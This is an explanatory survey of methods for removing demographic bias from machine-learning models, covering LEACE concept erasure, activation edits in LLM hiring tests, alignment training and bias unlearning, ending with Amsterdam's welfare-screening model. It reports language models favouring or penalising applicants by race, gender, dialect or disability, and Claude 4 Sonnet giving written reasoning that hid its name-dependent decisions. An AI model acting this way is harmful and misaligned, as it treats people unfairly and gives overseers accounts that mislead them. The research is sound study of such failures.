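*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear classifiers can predict an attribute no better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean activations. A group's average linear score equals the score of its average activations, so if those averages are the same across groups, every linear score has the same average in each group. Under the usual loss functions, any variation around that average only adds error, so a classifier does best by ignoring the activations. If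 the averages differ, a classifier can reduce its error by giving some weight to the difference.

For an attribute with two groups, the LEACE formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

Here δ is the difference between the two group means, μ is the mean of all the activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together. The fraction estimates how far the case lies towards one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ from the case's activations. Afterwards both group means equal μ. Using Σ⁻¹ to calculate the fraction makes this, on average, the smallest linear edit that achieves this result.

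In a similar test on the biographies, LEACE reduced the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting reversed almost two thirds of the reduction in the gap, although the guarantee still held.

### What the guarantee does not cover

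The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, to averages over all the cases, and to the data used to calculate the edit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well an erased attribute could be recovered outside those limits. They applied LEACE to the activations of four image networks, using celebrity photographs and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair to predict and the other to erase. They measured recovery by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the pictures used to fit the edit and about 0.55 on new ones. A small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on new pictures.

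The layers after an edit are also non-linear, so they might recover the attribute in the same way. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this with a version of INLP that uses neural classifiers to find what to subtract. However, *LEACE* reports that earlier non-linear methods that worked against one type of classifier did not work well against others. It speculates that no method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the activations, unless its designers know in detail how the data was generated.

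An edit at one layer also leaves the attribute in the activations for other tokens, and attention heads in later layers can retrieve it from there. The LEACE team therefore proposes editing every layer in order, which it calls concept scrubbing. Researchers fit the edit at the first layer, pass the edited activations on to the second, fit a new edit there, and so on. Fitting all the edits to the original network at once might not work, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

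The reliance on averages probably explains why refitting brought back much of the gender gap. Suppose a network has one activation that helps to distinguish surgeons from nurses, and 80% of the women in the data are nurses while 80% of the men are surgeons. These could be the averages after erasure (the numbers are invented):

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7 | 12 | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 12 = 8 |
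| Men | 4 | 9 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 8 |

The overall averages are equal, as LEACE requires, but within each profession women are 3 points higher. A classifier that also has information about profession can use that difference. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem and trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession.

Proxies can survive in a similar way. Suppose the hiring model that subtracts 8 points for a career break also has access to applicants' sex. LEACE makes men's and women's average scores equal by adding 4 points to every woman's score, which leaves the same errors as lowering the threshold for women. Erasure also doesn't correct a bad label, such as cost in the hospital case.

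### Measuring removal with something else

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported zero bias along the direction they had subtracted, and a linear classifier scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. The arithmetic guarantees both results, so measuring removal by the quantity a method was built to reduce shows only that the program ran correctly. More informative tests use new data, a different type of classifier, people with the same true outcome, or the decisions themselves.

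In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) applied INLP to BERT and two related models, and measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to an alternative. Removing gender lowered the overall bias score in all three models. Removing race did not, and it made the models less accurate on language tests.

### Fair in simple tests, biased in realistic ones

The same caution applies to tests that don't involve erasure. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. The résumés differed only in names and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and they averaged the results over all four.

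With short, simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The team then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the company's careers page. In some tests, the team also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. These changes produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "Yes" or "No" for a job at Meta.

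Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, a possible cause of the gaps, made little difference. Asking models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce one by adding a sentence to the prompt.

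Deleting the names did not prevent the bias. The researchers added a line to anonymous résumés saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to signal that an applicant was Black, and Georgetown and Emory to signal that an applicant was white. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse. A college can also suggest prestige or region, so this test alone doesn't prove that the models responded to race.

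The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The researchers searched it for references to race or gender and had GPT-4o review it, but found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. For one résumé, the model treated a military and government background as transferable experience when the applicant was named "Tamika Williams" and as a reason for rejection when the name was "Todd Baker".

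### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They found the directions for race and gender using a separate set of short, artificial texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, so the edit had to work on text unlike the text used to find the directions. They followed four steps at every layer.

1. Average the activations for each group, for instance texts about Black and white people, to get r₊ and r₋.
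2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, move the activations v for every token to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The last change, which they made for race and gender together, is an affine edit, meaning a projection followed by a shift. If one group averages 9 along u and the other 5, plain projection would set everyone's value to 0, which the network may never have encountered. The affine edit sets everyone's value to 7, the midpoint. In early trials, plain projection worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

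The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the race direction came from texts that did not use colleges as a signal. This is the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges. Because step 2 divides by the standard deviations, the group means may not be exactly equal after the edit, so LEACE's guarantee doesn't apply. The evidence that the edit works is its effect on interview decisions, which were not used to calculate the edit.

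The costs varied between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score | Share of candidates accepted in the realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that seems unlikely to fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group's acceptance rate would increase the average by only 6 points, but the average rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made this model more lenient overall. In the simple tests, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the side effect.

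The study also used résumés from only one occupation and prompts without detailed job descriptions. Employers who rent a closed model can't use the method unless the developer applies it for them.

### Does an edit carry over to new prompts?

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented applications for university places and jobs. Unlike the models in the later study, Gemma 2B favoured white and Asian names over Black and Latino ones. Telling it not to discriminate made the bias worse or led it to reject everyone.

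To locate race inside the model, the researchers searched for a set of directions along which copying one applicant's values into another applicant's run would change the decision in the same way as swapping the names. In Gemma, copying the values along 500 directions at one layer reproduced the effect of a new name in about 85% of cases. The researchers then replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average over all races. This reduced their bias score, which measures how much decisions vary with race for the same qualifications, by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring.

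Removing the directions altogether worked even better on admissions, but on hiring it made the model reject every applicant. Rejecting everyone gives a bias score of zero, which is why the researchers also recorded acceptance rates.

They also tested whether directions from the admissions task worked elsewhere.

| New setting | Bias score | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 7.3 → 2.7 | 4 points higher |
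| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | 37 points lower |
| Admissions, with race stated outright | 22.3 → 4.8 | 21 points higher |

Only the first result is a clear success. With the bulleted list, the edited model accepted at most about 5% of any group. When the application stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire layer reduced the bias about as much as the edit did, so the improvement may have had little to do with the race directions. The results for LLaMA were even weaker.

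Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks had better results. They used larger models, edited all layers and tokens instead of one layer at the last token, and removed one direction per attribute instead of 500. They also derived their directions from average activations, whereas Nguyen and Tan trained theirs to reproduce decisions on one form of prompt, so those directions may work only on that form. Neither study varied these choices one at a time.

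Results depend on the model and the method. In *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, Xia (2025) shifted the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B along a stereotype direction, and 97% of the answers were invalid. This doesn't contradict the better results, because Xia added a multiple of the direction to the activations instead of moving them to a midpoint. But developers have to test each edit on the model and prompts they will use, and check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

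### Letting a person choose what to remove

The methods described so far need examples labelled with the attribute. SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) relies on a person's judgement instead. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested it on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Reweighing or group DRO could not have worked, because there were no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to.

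The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT breaks these activations into features with sparse autoencoders and estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's answer. A person then looks at the texts in which the influential features are most active and decides which features are irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example. The researchers ablate the irrelevant features and can then retrain the classifier without them.

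They tested the result on biographies in which all four combinations of profession and gender were equally common. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
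| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to recognise gender. With the chosen features switched off, it did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Gender still predicted the answer perfectly in the one-sided biographies used for retraining, yet the classifier did not return to using gender. The ablation must have removed most of the gender information that the classifier could easily learn from. Refitting after LEACE had the opposite effect, but that test used 28 professions and a different model, so the two methods are not directly comparable.

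SHIFT depends on features that a person can recognise. Features for pronouns are easy to recognise, but a reviewer would probably have left in many of the features that Shan and Mueller found behind racial stereotypes, such as those for dates or computer code. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, where a bias could remain.

### When the task needs the attribute

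One objection to erasure is that some decisions depend on the attribute, or on something closely tied to it. The normal range of a blood test may differ between the sexes, and a language model needs gender to choose a pronoun. Ravfogel and colleagues found that erasure lowered accuracy more when the attribute was closely associated with the label. They trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones and varied how closely mood was associated with African American English. When there was no association, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in that dialect and 80% of the sad ones were not, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while the gap between the dialects shrank from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from using dialect as a shortcut, which erasure is meant to prevent.

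He and colleagues prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. When the attribute is associated with the correct answer, an edit can equalize the group means both overall and among people with the same correct answer only by removing all linear information about the answer. In the example of surgeons and nurses, the overall averages for women and men could match only because women and men differed within each profession. This is an internal version of the rule that a useful score can't satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ.

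The team therefore modified LEACE to remove only the differences among people with the same answer. They tested it on detecting collapsed lungs in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. Results are reported as AUCs.

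| Activations | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Collapsed lung, neural network | Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE badly damaged the linear diagnosis. The modified version avoided about three quarters of that loss and hid the chest tube about equally well, though neither version hid it completely. The study was about privacy, and a chest tube is not a protected attribute, but the same mathematics applies to race or sex.

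The objection is much weaker for hiring decisions. Two people with the same résumé should get the same answer, so the decision doesn't need their race or sex. Keeping an attribute from influencing a decision also doesn't require deleting the concept. Karvonen and Marks targeted only the decision, and some feature ablations reduce a stereotype while the model still recognises the group. In at least one case, making a language model more aware of race reduced its bias.

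The choice between the two versions of LEACE depends on whether the developer trusts the labels. Erasing differences only within each diagnosis preserves any link between the attribute and the diagnosis, which is reasonable if doctors have confirmed the diagnoses. But if managers wrongly rejected women for years, the same method applied to "hired" and "rejected" would preserve the link between being a woman and being rejected. Ordinary LEACE would weaken that link, but also any real association between sex and the qualifications for the job.

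## Alignment training in language models

Erasure edits a finished model, but developers of language models also try to control bias during alignment training, a late stage of training that teaches a model to behave acceptably. Researchers disagree about whether this stage removes the stereotypes a model learned from web text or only stops the model from stating them. They call a bias explicit if it appears when someone asks the model directly about a group, and implicit if it appears only in indirect tests.

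### What human feedback rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, describe three steps.

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on instructions with good answers.
2. Collect pairs of answers to the same request, have people mark the better one, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices.
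3. Have the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to raise the scores.

The reward model typically gives each answer a number r, and training fits these numbers to the formula

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the marked pairs.

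In alignment training, graders can score only the answers they see. Suppose a model advises a lender to refuse an applicant who writes in a dialect, and gives the applicant's short credit history as the reason. A grader would mark the answer down if it insulted people who write that way. But the grader doesn't see what the model would have advised if the same applicant had written in standard English, so training doesn't directly penalise a difference between the two recommendations. Training might still reduce the difference if the insult and the refusal depend on the same weights, but researchers have to test whether it does.

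### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for this kind of hidden difference with a paired test. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" as the next word. An adjective's score is

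q = average of log [ p(adjective | African American English) / p(adjective | standard English) ]

A positive score means the model links the adjective more with the dialect. No prompt mentioned race. The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It also used unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

The adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers named African Americans directly, the top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder,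 they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively.

To examine the effect of human feedback, the team compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability of the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans named directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect shown | −1.15 | −1.03 |

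Only the first change is statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. The comparison can't fully support that, because the two models probably differ in more than human feedback.

Barnhart and colleagues ran a more controlled test by applying three kinds of preference training to the same model, Llama 3 8B. The model's associations with named racial groups shifted, but its associations with dialect kept much the same pattern. Translating the training data into African American English didn't remove the pattern either. This model linked the dialect with both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives, so the pattern was not simply negative.

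Newer models still show a difference. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rate the same 2,019 tweet pairs on 12 traits. The models generally rated the African American English versions lower on traits such as intelligence and higher on traits such as rudeness. Most of the gaps were small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but they grew when the models saw both, with DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rising by 52%. That increase matters for employers who ask a model to rank applicants rather than score each one separately. However, the prompts asked about the tweets' content, so a lower rating for "sophistication" may partly be a judgement about informal writing.

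The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score the model had originally given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others when the model rated tweets separately, and the results were inconsistent when it rated them side by side. The paper gives conflicting lists of the traits that improved.

### Passing the direct test

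Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with a model that appeared fair. When a question about two people didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. For a list about home and work, the score is

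bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

If Julia gets six home words and two work words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A random assignment gives about 0 and a fully stereotyped one gives 1.

Across eight aligned models, the team found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The models also made stereotyped choices between people. Given a Black and a white candidate, GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white one for an executive job. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time.

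Results for models from 2025 are mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without having the models write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
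| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning didn't similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and bad events, so it doesn't seem to suppress associations in general. Reasoning may instead make a model more likely to classify the task as one about stereotypes and give the kind of answer its alignment training reinforced. If so, the low scores might not carry over to a task that looks less like a test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same split between direct and indirect tests for seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. They showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender", in both English and Spanish.

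### "Black" as a race and as a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether alignment training widens the split. It compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining, on 9,232 prompts about stereotypes linking Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. The direct prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The indirect prompts asked the model to pair the words itself.

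| | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Indirect: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias and made the implicit bias much stronger. But the implicit result depended on the words "black" and "white", which can also mean colours. When the researchers replaced these words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's figure for implicit bias was 38.5%, below an even split. The figure was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test, when the prompt made clear that the words were colours.

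To see how the network represents the two words, the team used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They asked the model whether a blank referred to race or colour, and replaced the activations for the blank with those for "black" or "white" from an indirect prompt. They then measured how the two answers' probabilities changed:

race-blind score = change in P(colour) − change in P(race)

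In the aligned model, the score for ambiguous prompts was 0.188, compared with 0.189 for prompts that were openly about colours and −0.345 for prompts with names. The model evidently treated the ambiguous words as colours. The base model scored −0.022, so it leaned neither way. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model therefore didn't apply what it had learned in alignment training about avoiding racial stereotypes.

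They tested this by making the model represent race. They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the indirect prompts. The share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2% overall, and from 90% to 57.5% for weapons. Inserting the activations worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms reduced the overall share further, to 42.4%.

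Adding information about race is the opposite of erasing it, but the two approaches need not conflict. Erasing it can help when it pushes a decision in one direction, and adding it can help when the model has learned to be careful about race but doesn't detect it.

One weakness of the explanation is that the team tested it in the aligned 8B model, which often agreed with direct stereotypes (61.1%, compared with 8.13% for the 70B model). The fine-tuning examples also mention racial disparities at work, so they may have taught the model new answers as well as a new reading of two words. Fine-tuning all the layers also raised the share of questions in another bias test that the model failed to answer clearly, from 0.7% to 16.8%.

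If the model processes "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect the symbolism of dark and light more than racial bias. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text the public will read, but a pairing that meets it doesn't show that the aligned model would treat a Black applicant worse.

### Do word associations predict decisions?

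Bai and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's word associations were linked to its decisions. For each one-point rise in the word-association score, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high, which would move a 50% chance to about 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings were already in its context when it made the decision. The decisions, such as whether a Black or a white child should draw "painful" or "joyful", were also similar to the word task.

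In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) tested altruism in 24 models, measuring word associations and choices separately. The correlation between the two was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.57. This result doesn't settle whether associations predict choices about race, because the sample is small, nearly half of the models had association scores close to the maximum, and altruism is a different subject.

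Hiring tests are more informative because they measure the decision itself. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's sex, race and disability. They compared ten aligned models with their base versions to isolate the effect of alignment.

| Candidates | Selection by aligned models, relative to otherwise identical candidates | Size of the effect after alignment, relative to the base models |
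|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 13% more often | 5.0 times |
| Black, compared with white | 8% more often | 5.1 times |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 6% less often | 2.5 times |

Alignment helped Black candidates in hiring, though it should have hurt them if the word associations with "black" had carried over. For disability, the word and decision tests agree, since Bai and colleagues found both negative associations and unfavourable decisions. An auditor can therefore use a word test to help choose which groups to check, but still needs a paired test on the actual decision.

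The base models' choices barely depended on qualifications. A model that picks nearly at random will treat all groups alike, so the small gaps between groups don't show that the base models were fair. Alignment made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to those weights, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew, while the disability penalty shrank.

Wang and colleagues looked for a source of the bias in Olmo 3's alignment data. In the safety data, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Content that argued for equal standing was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. These gaps may explain why alignment did not help disabled candidates, but the team did not retrain a model on more balanced data to test this.

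The direction of a gap also depends on what the model is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions that had the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. The versions also described the applicant differently, for instance as "decisive" or "empathetic". In a separate test that changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models still gave men higher estimates when acting as ordinary recruiters, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. A model could therefore favour women for interviews but estimate lower salaries for them. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which covers seven types of task and nine kinds of bias, also found that stereotyping after alignment depends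 on the task.

### Evidence that alignment training helps

The best evidence in favour of alignment training is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether OpenAI's chatbot gives users more stereotyped answers depending on their names. A language model compared the answers for harmful stereotypes, and human raters supported its judgements. Reinforcement learning after pretraining significantly reduced the bias. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the test used real requests and measured differences between users that a person reading one conversation could not have seen. Alignment training can therefore reduce subtle bias as well as openly prejudiced statements.

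That study concerns what a chatbot writes for its users, which is different from choosing among applicants. In hiring, the matched comparison by Wang and colleagues found that aligned models give much more weight to qualifications, but also more to sex and race. Other evidence suggests that alignment leaves much of a model's bias in place. Fuentes and Mueller found that instruction tuning mostly preserved the order in which models ranked groups by represented expertise. Anti-bias instructions can also fail once a hiring prompt becomes realistic.

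Training against one bias can affect another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that aligning three models on gender raised their average accuracy on bias questions by about 3%. But all three became significantly worse on questions about physical appearance that didn't give enough information to answer. When the questions contained the answer, the models improved on the other attributes as well as gender.

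### Unlearning a stereotype

Some researchers train the stereotype itself away. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, present BiasUnlearn, which uses pairs of sentences that differ in one stereotyped word. Its training goal combines three losses:

L = α₁L_forget + α₂L_retain + α₃L_KL

The first loss makes the stereotyped sentences less likely:

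L_forget = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)])

Here π is the probability the model now gives the stereotyped text y after the context x, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss has less effect as the stereotyped text becomes less likely, which helps protect the rest of the model, and β controls how quickly this effect weakens. The second loss trains the model on the counter-stereotyped sentences. The third keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones.

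The first two losses push in the same direction, so too much training would create the opposite stereotype. BiasUnlearn has two safeguards against this. It includes a few counter-stereotyped sentences among those to be forgotten, which partly counteracts the push. It also measures each type of bias during training and swaps the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sets if the model starts to prefer the counter-stereotyped sentences. One test model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 53.7% of pairs with the first safeguard and 44.7% without it, where an unbiased model would score 50%.

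The team also trained a correction on each base model and added the same weight changes to the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table shows how often that version preferred the stereotype.

| Instruction-tuned model | Before | After its own unlearning | With the base model's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.2% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

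The uncorrected base models scored 65.2% and 67.7%, so instruction tuning had hardly changed the preference. Since the same correction works before and after instruction tuning, Liu and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds these biases into the network and ordinary fine-tuning leaves them there. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found similar stability in the small model OLMo 2 1B. On another set of sentence pairs, where the ideal score is 0.5, the model scored 0.591 after instruction tuning, 0.599 after DPO and about 0.594 late in the final stage.

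BiasUnlearn also worked on sentence pairs from a second dataset, so it didn't just memorise its training examples. But all these scores measure which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability. An average of 50% could also hide strong stereotypes about some groups and reversed ones about others. The hiring results are another reason for caution, because they show that alignment can greatly change decisions about applicants while leaving sentence preferences almost unchanged.

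### Does a removed bias return?

Liu and colleagues expect models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model to stay essentially unbiased. Their transfer experiment supports this only indirectly, because they added the correction after instruction tuning instead of correcting a model and then fine-tuning it on something else.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training text with gendered words swapped, such as "she" for "he". The researchers corrected BERT and GPT-2 with a refined version of this method, fine-tuned them on other tasks, including predicting professions from biographies, and then measured bias in those tasks. The refined method did at least as well as the ordinary one, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the original bias came back.

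There is reason to expect some bias to return. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models, and propose fine-tuning with distributionally robust optimisation, the approach behind group DRO, instead. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning aligned models on computer code, which has nothing to do with social groups, generally made them less safe and less fair.

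*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the largest change. Fine-tuning raised the failure rate on gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, although every training example was acceptable in its own context. The models repeated behaviour from that context in one where it was inappropriate, much as a sexist character's lines may suit a novel but not careers advice. The researchers chose the data to produce this effect, so the figures don't apply to fine-tuning in general. The failures may also be newly learned behaviour rather than an old bias that returned.

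To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take two copies of a biased model, correct one, and fine-tune both on the same unrelated data, such as computer code. If the corrected copy's results on a paired hiring test moved back towards those of the uncorrected copy, the old bias would be returning. If both copies developed the same new gap, the fine-tuning data would be the more likely source.

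## Whether corrections hold after deployment

Fine-tuning can bring back a corrected bias, but a correction can also fail when the model's weights haven't changed. Developers choose and check a correction on past cases, and the model is then used on new ones. Researchers call the difference between the two sets of cases distribution shift. After deployment, users may also change the model's settings, or a supplier may replace the model.

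### Amsterdam's welfare check

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the history of Smart Check, a model Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers had been deciding which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people at home. The city found nothing wrong in more than half of those investigations. It wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often.

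The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the designers also avoided postcodes as a likely proxy for ethnic origin. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had deserved investigation. The city admitted that this label was partly a matter of opinion.

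Before using the model, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then checked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives this and other measures for the first model.

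| First model | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants in order (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

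The city then reweighted the training cases, giving less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more to their correct ones. It did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. It also seemed to be 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained.

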